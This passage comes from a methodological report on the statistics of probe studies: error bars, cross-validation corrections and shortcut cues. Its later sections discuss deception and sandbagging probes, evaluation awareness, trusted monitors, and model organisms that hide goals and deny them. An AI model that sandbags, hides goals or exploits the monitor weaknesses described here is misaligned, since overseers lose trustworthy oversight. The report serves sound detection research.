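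Researchers can also use the cluster bootstrap from the previous section, drawing conditions instead of negotiations and keeping all cells between different conditions in the draw. Gueyap Kounga (2026), in *Nonseparable Dyadic Regression*, compared this bootstrap with intervals that treat pairs as independent. In the simulations, the errors of two pairs with a common member had a correlation of one third. These are the shares of nominal 95% intervals that contained the true value of one of the estimated quantities:

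| Units | Pairs treated as independent | Units resampled |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 42% | 92% |
| 100 | 34% | 94% |
| 200 | 29% | 90% |

The naive intervals get worse as the study grows, because the number of pairs rises much faster than the number of units. Even a correlation of 0.05 lowered their coverage to 70% with 100 units. The smallest study in these simulations had 50 units. With only four conditions, a bootstrap resample contains fewer than three different ones on average, which leaves little data for estimating uncertainty.

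### Relabelling whole conditions

A permutation test does not rely on a large number of conditions. The Mantel test, a standard method for comparing two matrices over the same set of units, works as follows:

1. Calculate the correlation between the similarities and the transfer scores over all off-diagonal cells.
2. Keep the transfer matrix fixed and randomly reassign the condition names in the similarity matrix, moving each condition's row and column together.
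3. Recalculate the correlation for many reassignments, or for all K! of them if K is small.
4. Report the share of assignments, including the original one, whose correlation is at least as high as the original.

Moving whole rows and columns preserves the dependence between cells that share a condition. Shuffling the 90 cells individually would remove this dependence from the shuffled matrices, and the p-value would usually be too small.

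With four conditions (K = 4) there are only 24 relabellings, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/24, or about 0.042. In the running example, a correlation between similarity and transfer could therefore reach the usual threshold of 0.05 only if the original labelling gave the highest correlation of all 24. Five conditions allow 120 relabellings and a smallest p-value of about 0.008, and ten conditions allow more than 3.6 million relabellings.

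The test gives a p-value but no valid confidence interval, as Aronow and colleagues point out for permutation methods of this kind. A small p-value can also result from a superficial difference between conditions. Suppose ten conditions come from two groups of five with different text formats, transfer is high within groups and low between them, and the similarity measure depends only on format. The correlation would be perfect. Only 1 in 126 relabellings preserves the two groups, so the p-value would be 0.008, even though the similarity measure contains no information about the concept.

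### Leaving out every pair that touches a held-out condition

Researchers who want to predict transfer in new conditions should test the prediction on new conditions. Holding out only the cell from A to B is not enough, because the remaining cells still show how well A works for training and how hard B is to test on. They have to exclude every cell that involves A or B, fit the relationship on the others and then predict the held-out cell. The average squared error is

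CV = (1/n) · Σ_ij (y_ij − ŷ_ij)²

where n is the number of held-out cells, y_ij is the measured score and ŷ_ij is the prediction from cells that involve neither i nor j. This is leave-pair-out validation. It leaves (K − 2)(K − 3) ordered cells for fitting, which is 56 of 90 for K = 10. For K = 4, only two cells remain, and they come from the same pair.

Gueyap Kounga simulated the effect of using the weaker version. The task was to estimate an outcome for a pair from other pairs with similar characteristics, using cross-validation to choose the bandwidth, which sets how wide a range of pairs to average over. The naive method removed only the held-out pair, while leave-pair-out validation also removed every pair that shared a member with it. The best bandwidth was known because the data were simulated.

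| Units | Method | Average bandwidth chosen | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | naive | 0.183 | 0.0086 |
| 50 | leave-pair-out | 0.381 | 0.0060 |
| 50 | best possible | 0.382 | 0.0046 |
| 100 | naive | 0.151 | 0.0048 |
| 100 | leave-pair-out | 0.316 | 0.0034 |
| 100 | best possible | 0.323 | 0.0027 |

The naive method chose bandwidths less than half as wide as the best ones, and its error was about 40% higher than that of leave-pair-out validation. Pairs that share a member with the held-out pair carry information about its error, so a narrow average that closely follows them appears to predict well. When the simulated errors were independent, the two methods performed almost equally. Gueyap Kounga proves that the expected leave-pair-out score equals unavoidable noise plus the error of an estimate from two fewer units, but does not prove that the score always selects the best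 bandwidth.

### How much the correction changes in practice

Political scientists have measured the effect of treating pairs as independent in research on pairs of countries, but this report has no comparable reanalysis of probe studies. *Dyadic Clustering in International Relations* (Carlson, Incerti and Aronow, 2023) reanalysed 22 studies from one leading journal, with 691 estimates of the main relationships studied. None of the studies had used dyadic-robust standard errors in its main analysis.

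The corrected standard errors were on average 1.74 times the published ones, which Carlson and colleagues summarise as published errors about half as large as they should be. The ratio ranged from 0.90 to 4.16 between studies. Of the statistically significant results, 67% stayed significant after the correction, because many estimates were large relative to even the corrected errors. Many of the original studies had already grouped repeated observations of the same pair, so much of the increase came from pairs that shared a country.

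Aronow and colleagues' reanalysis of a well-known study of armed disputes shows the effects of correcting for repeated observations of the same pair and for countries shared between pairs. The data had 39,988 yearly observations of 1,178 pairs from 146 countries. Joint membership in international organisations had an estimated effect of −0.011 on the log-odds of a dispute. The standard error was 0.002 when all observations were treated as independent, 0.005 when observations of the same pair were grouped, and 0.008 when shared countries were taken into account. The estimate was therefore more than five standard errors below zero without the corrections, but less than one and a half standard errors below zero after accounting for shared countries.

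These ratios cannot be used to correct transfer matrices. There are hundreds of countries, but a probe study often has around ten conditions, and the size of the correction depends on how strongly each country or condition affects all its pairs.

### Pairs that depend on each other without a common member

All these corrections assume that two pairs are independent if they share no member. Cranmer and Desmarais (2015), in *A Critique of Dyadic Design*, argue that this is often false in international politics. Britain's alliance with France before the First World War and Germany's with Austria-Hungary shared no country, but one was partly a response to the other. If such links are also related to the explanatory variable, leaving them out biases the estimate itself, and correcting the standard error can't fix that. Carlson and colleagues likewise warn that dyadic clustering is "not a panacea"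 and still understates uncertainty when pairs with no shared member influence each other.

Conditions in a probe study can be linked by how researchers made them. In the truthfulness study, the language model Gemini-3-Pro wrote the definitional, empirical, logical and fictional claims, and then false versions of them. Training a probe on definitional claims and testing it on empirical ones uses none of the same datasets as training on logical claims and testing on fictional ones, but a quirk in how Gemini phrases false claims could raise both scores. Dyadic-robust standard errors would treat these two tests as independent.

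A stricter analysis would treat the four datasets as one family and hold them out together. With ten datasets, that leaves 30 cells among the other six for fitting and 12 cells within the family for testing. The 48 cells that pair a family member with one of the other six belong in neither set.

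## Error bars computed from overlapping folds and repeated seeds

Even a single cell of the transfer matrix can have an error bar that is too narrow. Researchers often report a diagonal score as an average over folds with a standard deviation, such as 0.82 ± 0.04, and some repeat the cross-validation with other random seeds to get more scores. If they calculate a standard error as though every fold were an independent experiment, they underestimate how much the result would change with new items, because all the folds come from the same items.

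### What the folds have in common

In the running example, five-fold cross-validation by item trains each probe on 80 of the 100 negotiations. Any two of these training sets share 60 negotiations, so an unusual batch among them affects both probes. The test folds do not overlap, but each is also training data for the other four probes.

Suppose that each fold's score has variance σ² and that any two scores have correlation r. The average of J scores then has variance σ²(1 + (J − 1)r)/J, by the same formula as for several rows from one trial. The spread between folds is also misleading. An error that all the folds share moves every score in the same direction and leaves their spread unchanged, so the sample variance S² averages only σ²(1 − r). Dividing S² by J therefore gives a variance that is too small by a factor of

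1 + J·r/(1 − r)

With five folds and r = 0.2, this factor is 2.25. Repeating the five folds ten times gives 50 scores, and if r stays at 0.2, the factor rises to 13.5, although the study has no more items.

### The Nadeau–Bengio correction

Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, proposed a correction that needs only the fold scores and the sizes of the training and test sets. The usual squared standard error is S²/J. They replace it with

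S² · (1/J + n_test/n_train)

This amounts to assuming that r equals the share of the data in each test set, n_test/(n_train + n_test), since r/(1 − r) is then n_test/n_train.

| Procedure | Scores | 1/J | Corrected factor | Standard error grows by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five folds, once | 5 | 0.200 | 0.450 | 1.5 |
| Five folds, ten repeats | 50 | 0.020 | 0.270 | 3.7 |
| Ten folds, once | 10 | 0.100 | 0.211 | 1.5 |
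| Ten folds, five repeats | 50 | 0.020 | 0.131 | 2.6 |

For example, AUROCs of 0.78, 0.84, 0.81, 0.88 and 0.79 have a mean of 0.82 and a standard deviation of 0.041. The usual standard error is 0.018 and the corrected one is 0.027. If 50 scores from ten repeats had the same standard deviation, the usual standard error would fall to 0.006, but the corrected one only to 0.021. With five folds, the corrected standard error cannot fall below half the standard deviation, however often the researchers repeat the procedure.

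The correction can change a conclusion. In a worked example by Baygin and colleagues, one algorithm beats another by 0.025 on average over 50 splits, each of which uses a tenth of the data for testing. The differences have a standard deviation of 0.040. An ordinary paired t-test gives p = 0.000055, while the corrected test gives p = 0.091.

Researchers have to apply the correction to the scores of individual folds. Some average the folds within each repeat and then apply it to the averages, which vary much less. If ten such averages had a standard deviation of 0.01, the formula would give 0.006 instead of 0.021.

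### Why the correction is only approximate

Nadeau and Bengio derived their value of r for repeated random splits, assuming that the score on a test item depends only on that item and the size of the training set. Under this assumption, the scores from two random splits correlate because their test sets share some items. The test sets within a single run of five-fold cross-validation share no items, so the same argument would give r = 0. The factor of 1.5 is therefore a rough allowance for the shared training data. Nadeau and Bengio note that the correction can be too large or too small.

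The fold scores do not determine r, because they give only a mean and a sample variance, while the true mean, σ² and r are all unknown. A sample variance of 0.0016 over five folds is consistent with σ² = 0.0016 and r = 0, which gives a standard error of 0.018. It is equally consistent with σ² = 0.0032 and r = 0.5, which gives a standard error of 0.044. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no estimator of the variance of the mean score is unbiased for every distribution of data.

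Theorists can calculate r in special cases. *Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests* (2026) does so for one family of cross-validated tests. With five folds and many input variables, r approaches about 0.16 instead of the assumed 0.20. The corrected standard error is then about 8% too large, while the uncorrected one is 28% too small. According to the paper, correcting the variance does not help if the estimate is not normally distributed.

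### How often researchers ignore the overlap

*Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, May 2026) searched five years of leading journals for studies that compared the performance of predictive models. It found 210 studies that had clearly applied a statistical test to results from cross-validation folds, and 204 of them (97%) used a test that assumes the folds are independent. This share did not fall over time and was no lower in studies that published their data or code. The survey covered biomedical research, so the 97% is not an estimate for probe studies.

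To measure the consequences, Zeng and colleagues ran simulations in 420 scenarios, which differed in dataset, sample size, label noise and tuning method. In each scenario, they made two copies of a dataset and shuffled the labels of a different set of examples in each copy, keeping the share of shuffled labels the same. Models trained on the two copies are equally good on average, so a test at the 5% level should give a significant difference in at most 5% of cases.

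The paired t-test found a significant difference between equally good methods in about 19% of cases after a single run of ten-fold cross-validation and in 77% after 30 repeats, and the rate rose towards 100% with further repetition. Two equally good methods will almost always differ slightly on any finite dataset, and repeating cross-validation measures that accidental difference more and more precisely. If r is 0.1, as the Nadeau–Bengio correction assumes for ten folds, the formula above predicts false positive rates of about 15% and 74%. The measured rates are slightly higher, which suggests that the real correlation was often above 0.1.

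The corrected test also had too many false positives in 19% of scenarios with five folds and 44% with ten. In a second set of simulations, built differently, it kept to the 5% level. DeLong's test, a standard way to compare two AUROCs, treats every prediction as independent. On the one dataset where Zeng and colleagues tried it, its false positive rate was 21% after one run and 77% after 30 repeats.

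Zeng and colleagues stress that a finding can still be true when the test behind it is invalid. The invalid test does not change the average score, and a large difference may remain significant with a valid test.

### The SHARP test

Zeng and colleagues propose a test that estimates the missing correlation from the data. They call it SHARP, for "split-half repeated". To compare two kinds of probe on the same items, it would work as follows:

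1. Divide the items at random into two halves, A and B.
2. Run cross-validation for both probes within each half, and average the difference between their scores. This gives one number per half, D_A and D_B.
3. Repeat with new random halves, for example 60 times.
4. Estimate the variance σ² of these numbers and the correlation ρ between numbers from different repeats.
5. Divide the overall average difference by its standard error.

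The two halves have no items in common, so D_A and D_B from the same repeat are independent, and half of their squared difference equals σ² on average. Numbers from different repeats come from overlapping sets of items, and half of their squared difference averages only σ²(1 − ρ). Comparing the two quantities reveals ρ, which ordinary cross-validation cannot do. With J repeats, the overall average has variance

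σ² · (1/(2J) + ρ·(J − 1)/J)

For J = 60, σ = 0.06 and ρ = 0.4, the standard error is 0.038. Treating the 120 numbers as independent would give 0.005.

In the simulations, SHARP kept false positives near 5% in almost all scenarios, and its 95% intervals contained the true difference about 96% of the time. With five folds, it detected real differences more often than the other valid tests, although in the second set of simulations the corrected t-test did about as well.

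SHARP's main disadvantage is that every model trains on less than half of the data. In the running example, five folds within a half leave 40 negotiations for training instead of 80. For a signal of s = 1 in 100 dimensions, the earlier formula for new trials then gives an AUROC of 0.78 instead of 0.83. A simple probe may beat a complex one with 40 training items and lose to it with 80, so SHARP could favour the wrong one. Zeng and colleagues consider the corrected t-test a reasonable alternative for small samples.

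Nadeau and Bengio had earlier proposed estimating the variance from the difference between the scores on two independent halves of the data, and using that estimate for the score on the full data. They expected this to overestimate the variance, because models trained on less data usually vary more.

### Pairs of items that never meet in a fold

O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, separate two sources of variation. Sampling variance comes from which items the researchers happened to collect, and split noise from how they assigned those items to folds. For R repeats of the same cross-validation, the average score has

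variance = sampling variance + split noise / R

More repeats make the score less dependent on how the data are split, but they cannot reduce the sampling variance. The spread between repeats measures only the variation caused by splitting the same data differently.

For a score that averages over single items, such as accuracy, the estimate from ordinary k-fold cross-validation usually depends little on which items land in which fold. Its variance is also roughly the same for any number of folds, despite the common claim that more folds make the estimate noisier because their training sets overlap more.

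AUROC behaves differently because it compares pairs of items. When researchers calculate it within each fold, they compare each deceptive negotiation only with the honest ones in the same fold. The running example has 50 × 50 = 2,500 deceptive-honest pairs, but five balanced folds use only 5 × 10 × 10 = 500 of them, and ten use 10 × 5 × 5 = 250. The random split determines which pairs are used, and this adds noise that grows with the number of folds. In O'Connell and Speiser's simulations, AUROC varied less with five folds than with ten at all three sample sizes.

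Pooling the scores of all folds would use every pair, but it compares scores from different probes and can give a probe with no signal an AUROC below 0.5, for reasons given in an earlier section. Paired k-fold cross-validation avoids both problems. The researchers divide the deceptive and the honest items into five folds each and hold out every combination of one deceptive and one honest fold in turn. This takes 25 fits instead of five, each still trained on 80 negotiations. It compares each of the 2,500 pairs once, and the same probe scores both items in a pair. Repeating ordinary cross-validation also reduces the noise from missing pairs but does not eliminate it.

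The theory assumes independent observations, so each negotiation in the running example would have to contribute a single score, such as the average over its ten turns.

### A probe tested on 17 honest dialogues

Before running any transfer tests, the researcher who studied five small open models tried a single split within one dataset and got an AUROC between 0.88 and 0.97, depending on the seed. The roleplay dataset has 84 honest and 203 deceptive dialogues, so a fifth of it contains only about 17 honest ones.

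Chance can account for that range. If scores follow a normal distribution and the true AUROC is 0.93, an AUROC measured on 17 honest and 41 deceptive dialogues has a sampling error of about 0.035. The highest and lowest of half a dozen such results would typically differ by about 0.09.

The researcher then switched to five-fold cross-validation by dialogue, which tests every dialogue once and so uses all 84 honest ones. This reduced the sampling error to about 0.015. For Llama-3.1-8B, the result was 0.9365, which is 0.0035 below the minimum of 0.94 set in advance, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. The scores from the five folds alone still do not provide a valid error bar.

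The study computed its error bars by resampling whole dialogues 1,000 times, keeping the numbers of honest and deceptive dialogues constant. This includes the uncertainty from the choice of test dialogues and, like the cluster bootstrap for negotiations, counts each dialogue once. It leaves out the uncertainty from training, because every resample uses scores from already trained probes. The standard errors of 0.012 to 0.016 for the transfer from roleplay to sandbagging therefore apply to five particular probes, and training on another 287 roleplay dialogues would have produced different probes.

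How much this omission matters depends on the question. *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* (2020) constructs intervals from the spread of losses on individual test items. These intervals are valid for the average error of the models trained in that run, which is enough for someone who plans to use those models. A claim about what probes of this kind can learn from roleplay data also has to account for how results vary with the training data.

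In *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, Alve (2026) simulated studies in which each participant supplied several recordings, the labels had no relation to the data, and the folds kept participants together. Resampling participants produced a significant result in 10% to 17% of cases, instead of the expected 5%. Treating every recording as independent did so in 70% to 80%. Shuffling the labels of whole participants and rerunning the entire analysis each time lowered the rate to between 2.5% and 10%. Each figure comes from only 40 to 60 simulated studies, so the exact rates are uncertain.

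Alve's permutation test can show that a probe beats chance but does not give an error bar for its score. To get one, researchers can resample the items and repeat the whole cross-validation on each resample. They must keep all copies of an item in the same fold, or the resampling will cause leakage. O'Connell and Speiser note that a refined version of this method needs thousands of fits, which is practical for linear probes on saved activations.

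### Another seed, another sample, another condition

An error bar can describe how much a score would change with another seed, another sample of items or another condition.

| What might change | What the researchers vary | What the error bar leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The seed | the assignment to folds, and the starting weights if the probe is a neural network | new items and new conditions |
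| The sample of items | the test items, and the training items too if the claim is about the method | new conditions |
| The condition | the conditions, as in the previous section | differences from conditions unlike those sampled |

The uncertainty from the seed can be much smaller than the sampling error. Suppose the probe for condition A has an AUROC of 0.80, and ten seeds give five-fold averages with a standard deviation of 0.01. Averaging over the seeds reduces the uncertainty from the seed to 0.003. The sampling error with only 50 items per class is still about 0.044, and that excludes any uncertainty from the training data. A report of "0.80 ± 0.003 over ten seeds" would correctly describe the uncertainty from the seed, but a reader could easily take it for the uncertainty about new negotiations.

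Researchers should compute the error bar on the gap between a diagonal and a transfer score by resampling the items and recalculating both scores from each draw. If each score has a standard error of 0.044 and their errors are independent, the gap has a standard error of 0.062. If both tests use the same 100 negotiations and their errors correlate at 0.8, the gap's standard error falls to 0.028. A gap of 0.08 would then be nearly three standard errors from zero, even though the two scores' separate 95% intervals overlap.

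## Shortcuts that remain after a clean split

Researchers can hold out every related row, choose all settings on training data and calculate correct error bars, and still misread a high transfer score. A split determines which rows the probe is trained on, but not how deceptive rows differ from honest ones. In the running example, suppose the instructions for deceptive negotiations are longer than those for honest ones in all four conditions. A probe that detects long instructions will classify new negotiations correctly in every condition. No assignment of negotiations to folds can expose this shortcut, because length predicts the label equally well in the training and test data.

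When a probe relies on a cue that goes with the label, its score is correct for new data with the same cue, unlike a score inflated by item overlap. Interpreting that score as a measure of deception is a mistake, which matters when the probe is applied to data where the cue is missing or goes with the other label.

To see how large the difference can be, suppose that the label shifts activations by s along a deception direction and by t along a cue direction at right angles to it. With ample training data, the simple probe's direction is the sum of the two shifts. Its AUROC on new items is

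cue goes with the label: Φ(√2·√(s² + t²))

cue is the same in every row: Φ(√2·s² / √(s² + t²))

cue goes with the opposite label: Φ(√2·(s² − t²) / √(s² + t²))

With t = 1.5, the results are as follows:

| Cue in the target condition | No deception signal, s = 0 | Weak signal, s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Goes with the label, as in the source | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Unrelated to the label | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| The same in every row | 0.50 | 0.59 |
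| Goes with the opposite label | 0.02 | 0.04 |

If all conditions share the cue, every transfer score will be about 0.98 or 0.99, whether or not the model represents deception.

### Two labels that agree on all the training data

In the extreme case, the cue and the concept agree on every training row. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing and studied it in a game where the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one. On ally trials, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those trials could be detecting either. On rival trials they are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for the true bit and its AUROC for the required answer add up to exactly 1.

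One Gemma-2-9B model had learned through rewards to lie to rivals every time. The true bit was clearly still present in its final-layer activations, because a probe trained on both ally and rival trials recovered it with an AUROC of 1.000. A probe trained only on ally trials scored 0.006 on the same test activations, which alone could suggest that the model had hidden the truth. The probe trained on both kinds of trial had about twice as many training rows, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from separating the two labels.

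Testing on held-out ally trials would not have revealed the ambiguity. With one set of instructions for Llama-3.1-8B, two probes classified held-out ally trials perfectly but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials.

### Detectors that recognise the model

The cue can also be which model wrote the text. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* (Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues) tested whether a detector trained on honest and deceptive text would catch sandbagging. The detector read embeddings, which are vectors that summarise a text, and had no access to the tested model's activations.

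In an evaluation that mixed several models, the detector caught 89% of sandbagged answers (95% interval 82% to 94%). When the honest and deceptive answers came from the same model, it caught 2% (0% to 8%). The same approach also distinguished one model's honest answers from another's with high accuracy. Lin and colleagues conclude that the detector had learned to identify models.

*Same Question, Different Lies* reports a related problem in trusted monitoring, where a model that researchers trust rates another model's output for suspicious behaviour. The ratings partly tracked whether an answer was wrong (r = −0.66), but a model can give a wrong answer because it does not know the right one. An alternative method, cross-context consistency, caught 67% of sandbagging with 5% false alarms. The paper explains that a model that lacks an ability is confused in a consistent way across paraphrases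 of a question, whereas one that pretends to lack it makes choices that lead to inconsistencies.

A probe on activations can take the same shortcut if honest and deceptive transcripts have different authors, even when a single model reads them all. To prevent this, Hollinsworth and colleagues added examples from other sources wherever their training data included lies that a model had generated itself, so that authorship would not predict the label. They also balanced the labels and controlled for length and number of messages.

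### Removing the textual evidence

Some transcripts contain text that states the behaviour, such as a system prompt that tells the model to underperform or reasoning in which the model writes that it will. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (ICML 2026) measured how much probes depend on such text in tests of sandbagging, sycophancy and bias. When the study filtered out the tokens containing this evidence, as is standard when evaluating monitors that read only a model's output, the probes' AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

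Filtering may also remove legitimate signal. A model that plans to sandbag may represent the plan most strongly while reasoning about it, and a monitor with access to activations could read them at that point. The method of removal also matters. Deleting the instruction before running the model removes the model's reason to sandbag, but if researchers only skip the instruction's activations, those of later tokens still reflect it.

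A drop in an existing probe's score is also a poor measure of how much signal remains. In the example above with s = 0.5, making the cue the same in every row lowers the AUROC from 0.99 to 0.59, but a new probe trained without the cue would reach 0.76. Researchers should therefore retrain the probe on the filtered data as well.

The ICML study partly addresses the objection by testing probes on model organisms, which are models trained to show a particular behaviour. These models never put the behaviour into words, so there was nothing to filter. Probes for bias scored 0.58 on them, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests, and probes for sandbagging scored 0.51, compared with 0.89.

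A probe can fail on a model organism because the model does not represent its behaviour as deceptive. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested eight organisms trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. They compared each organism's denials of its own goal with its denials of goals it did not have, so a probe could not tell them apart by recognising the model. It could not rely on the text either, since the same denial was a lie from one organism and true from another. Probes reached AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight organisms, which shows that they can detect some lies without textual evidence.

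The weakest result was 0.63, for an organism trained to sandbag on mathematics. It rose to 0.93 when the context included an example of the hidden behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the organism did not necessarily believe it had the goal until it saw the example. But one would also expect this rise if the probe needed textual evidence.

Another simple method is to ask the model whether it answered truthfully and compare the probabilities of an admission and a denial. Its median AUROC over the eight organisms was 0.913, about the same as the probe's 0.908.

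### Benchmark format and evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. Researchers often look for it with probes trained on benchmark questions and real user prompts, which also differ in format. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated context from format in a 2×2 design:

- **Evaluation, benchmark format:** questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three standard benchmarks.
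- **Evaluation, casual format:** opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue benchmark.
- **Deployment, casual format:** opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of real chats.
- **Deployment, benchmark format:** the ShareGPT messages, rewritten by a language model as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.

The standard probe learned to separate benchmark questions from casual ShareGPT messages of similar length. A second probe trained on all four groups. The table gives the share of prompts that each classified as evaluation, at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

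| Prompts | Standard training | Training on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation, casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Deployment, casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deployment, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's classifications depended almost entirely on format. When Devbunova had the ShareGPT messages rewritten in an academic tone but without a benchmark template, the probe classified about 0% of them as evaluation, so it was responding to layout, not formal language. Some of the benchmark-style rewrites initially included answers by mistake, and removing these raised the share of multiple-choice rewrites classified as evaluation from 55–70% to 94–95%.

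Devbunova concludes that a probe can learn the context once format no longer predicts it. However, the source dataset still predicts the label. Every deployment prompt comes from ShareGPT and every evaluation prompt from one of the four benchmarks, so the second probe may have learned to recognise typical ShareGPT content. Its test data was also a 20% split of the same pool, so unless that split kept both versions of a message together, the training data contained the other version of some test messages.

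The second probe classified all 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, as deployment. The probe may have learned to detect particular datasets, or the model may not represent harmful requests as tests.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) controls format more tightly. It builds a probe from 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair share a task, match in style, length and topic, and differ only in framing. For example, one version may mention a benchmark. Format can no longer explain the probe's score, but words such as "benchmark" and "test" still can.

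### A stress test of lie detectors

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (September 2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested eight published kinds of probe for several shortcuts at once. They had three models answer yes-or-no questions, once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 personas that deny established facts, such as a flat-earther. The assistant's answers were true and the personas' answers were false. Most earlier probes had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B, but a probe could have predicted every label from the system prompt alone.

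The researchers therefore placed both answers after the persona's system prompt. They also built three tests in which truth goes against a possible cue:

- **Likelihood:** earlier rounds of a quiz reward wrong answers, so the model expects another one.
- **Persona belief:** the model plays someone who privately holds a false belief but need not express it.
- **Compliance:** only the wrong answer follows the formatting instructions. For "What is 7+6?" with an instruction to use square brackets, the true answer is "(13)" and the false one "[11]".

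These are the AUROCs of some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training data of the probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the persona prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stated under honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Honest and deceptive roleplay | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
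| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

All the earlier probes scored below 0.5 on the compliance test except one, which had an AUROC of only 0.196 on the ordinary persona data. Inserting answers the model would not have given in that context does not by itself explain the drops in the middle column. When the researchers placed both answers after the assistant's prompt instead, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991.

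The new probe's training data include questions where the system prompt requires the wrong answer, so obedience and truth conflict. Its perfect score on the compliance test is therefore unsurprising, as von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge. Its high scores on the personas are better evidence of generalisation, because its training data did not include them.

A probe can pass such a test and still respond to the cue. By the formula above, a probe with s = 1.5 and t = 1 would have an AUROC of 0.84 with the cue reversed, because its deception signal outweighs the cue. There may also be cues that nobody has tested. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three tests but 0.171 when both answers followed the persona prompt.

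The results also depend on how a lie is defined. Von Klinski and colleagues count any answer that contradicts what the default assistant believes as a lie. A probe that tracks the persona's beliefs fails by this standard, but it might still detect when the persona says something it does not believe.

### Text-only classifiers

The easiest check for shortcuts is to train a classifier on the text alone, with the same labels and folds as the probe. Researchers often use TF-IDF, which counts words and gives less weight to common ones, followed by logistic regression. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) accepts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both a text classifier and a rule that always predicts the most common label.

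In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), TF-IDF reached AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.97 on sycophantic responses. The activation probe scored only 0.01 to 0.03 higher for Gemma and 0.03 to 0.08 higher for Llama. These small margins give little reason to think that the probe detects more than TF-IDF does, though they do not prove that it uses the same words.

A probe that beats TF-IDF may still be relying on more complex features of the text. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) points out that word counts miss negation and sarcasm, so a classifier based on them can misclassify a phrase like "not bad". *Structured but Silent* (2026) made the check more demanding by adding a classifier on sentence embeddings when it tested whether probes can identify the capabilities a query requires. On 220 queries with misleading wording, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B got 60.45% completely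 right, compared with 38.64% for word counts and 37.27% for the embedding classifier. The probe had information that these classifiers lacked, but its accuracy had been 94.02% on ordinary queries, so the misleading wording lowered its accuracy too.

### Probes at the embedding layer

Researchers can also train a probe on the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the model's first layer. These vectors do not depend on the surrounding text, so a high score means that individual words are enough to predict the label. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a study of ten emotions, reports accuracies of 54.5% for the embedding probe, 54.6% for TF-IDF and 63.6% for the best probe, at layer 11. Chance was 10%, so the embedding probe achieved 83% of the best probe's margin over chance.

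This check needs embeddings from the whole text. If the probe reads only the last token and every prompt ends with the same token, it will score at chance even if the rest of the prompt contains many cues.

Probing an early layer is a less strict version of the same check. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, trained probes to tell whether people sharing something they had made wanted recognition or criticism. Each pair of messages ended identically, and only the opening clause revealed the intent. When the two classes used distinctive words, the probe was perfect at every layer tested. Kwon then used eight phrasings for each intent and tested on phrasings not used in training. Accuracy fell to 0.74 at layer 6 but was still 1.00 at layer 24, while a word-count classifier scored 0.48.

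A probe score that rises with depth shows that the model has computed something beyond single words, but that something could be just the meaning of a cue. In Kwon's data, only people who wanted criticism made an explicit request, so Kwon added requests to both classes. The probe still reached 0.90 to 1.00 on four models, compared with 0.69 for word counts.

### Changing the cue but not the label

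A matched contrast tests a suspected cue directly by changing the cue, keeping the label and checking whether the probe's score moves. Devbunova's rewritten ShareGPT messages are one example. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes for malicious requests flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". *Position* (2026) tested the deception probes of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues on honest texts with features typical of deception, and the probes often flagged harmless sarcasm and recitation.

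False alarm rates can also rise because the threshold does not suit the new data. Comparing an item's scores with and without the cue avoids this problem. A clear difference shows that the probe responds to the cue, provided the edit changed nothing else. If there is no difference, the researchers have ruled out only that cue.

The results of removing a cue are harder to interpret. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that AUROCs for malicious intent fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after predictive words were removed. If those words had been the only signal, the score should have fallen to about 0.5, although even a random direction can sometimes score below 0.10. The paper also proposes pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with the same vocabulary, to test whether the probe can distinguish intent when the words do not help.

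### Comparing sources with the same label

When data come from several models or datasets, researchers can apply the trained deception probe to honest rows only and calculate how well its scores separate the sources. The AUROC should be about 0.5. A value far from 0.5 suggests that the probe responds to the source, unless the honest rows differ in how misleading they are. Training a new probe to separate the sources is less informative, because activations nearly always contain some trace of where a text came from.

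In *Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data*, Schuler and Schuler (2026) trained a neural network to distinguish mutant from normal mice, using skull scans pooled from 23 studies. The network was 87.2% accurate, but a classifier given only the study each mouse came from was 87.4% accurate. The network misclassified 4% of normal mice from studies without mutants and 68% of normal mice from studies that also had mutants. Its AUROC was 0.927 overall and 0.729 in the nine studies with both mutant and normal mice in the test set.

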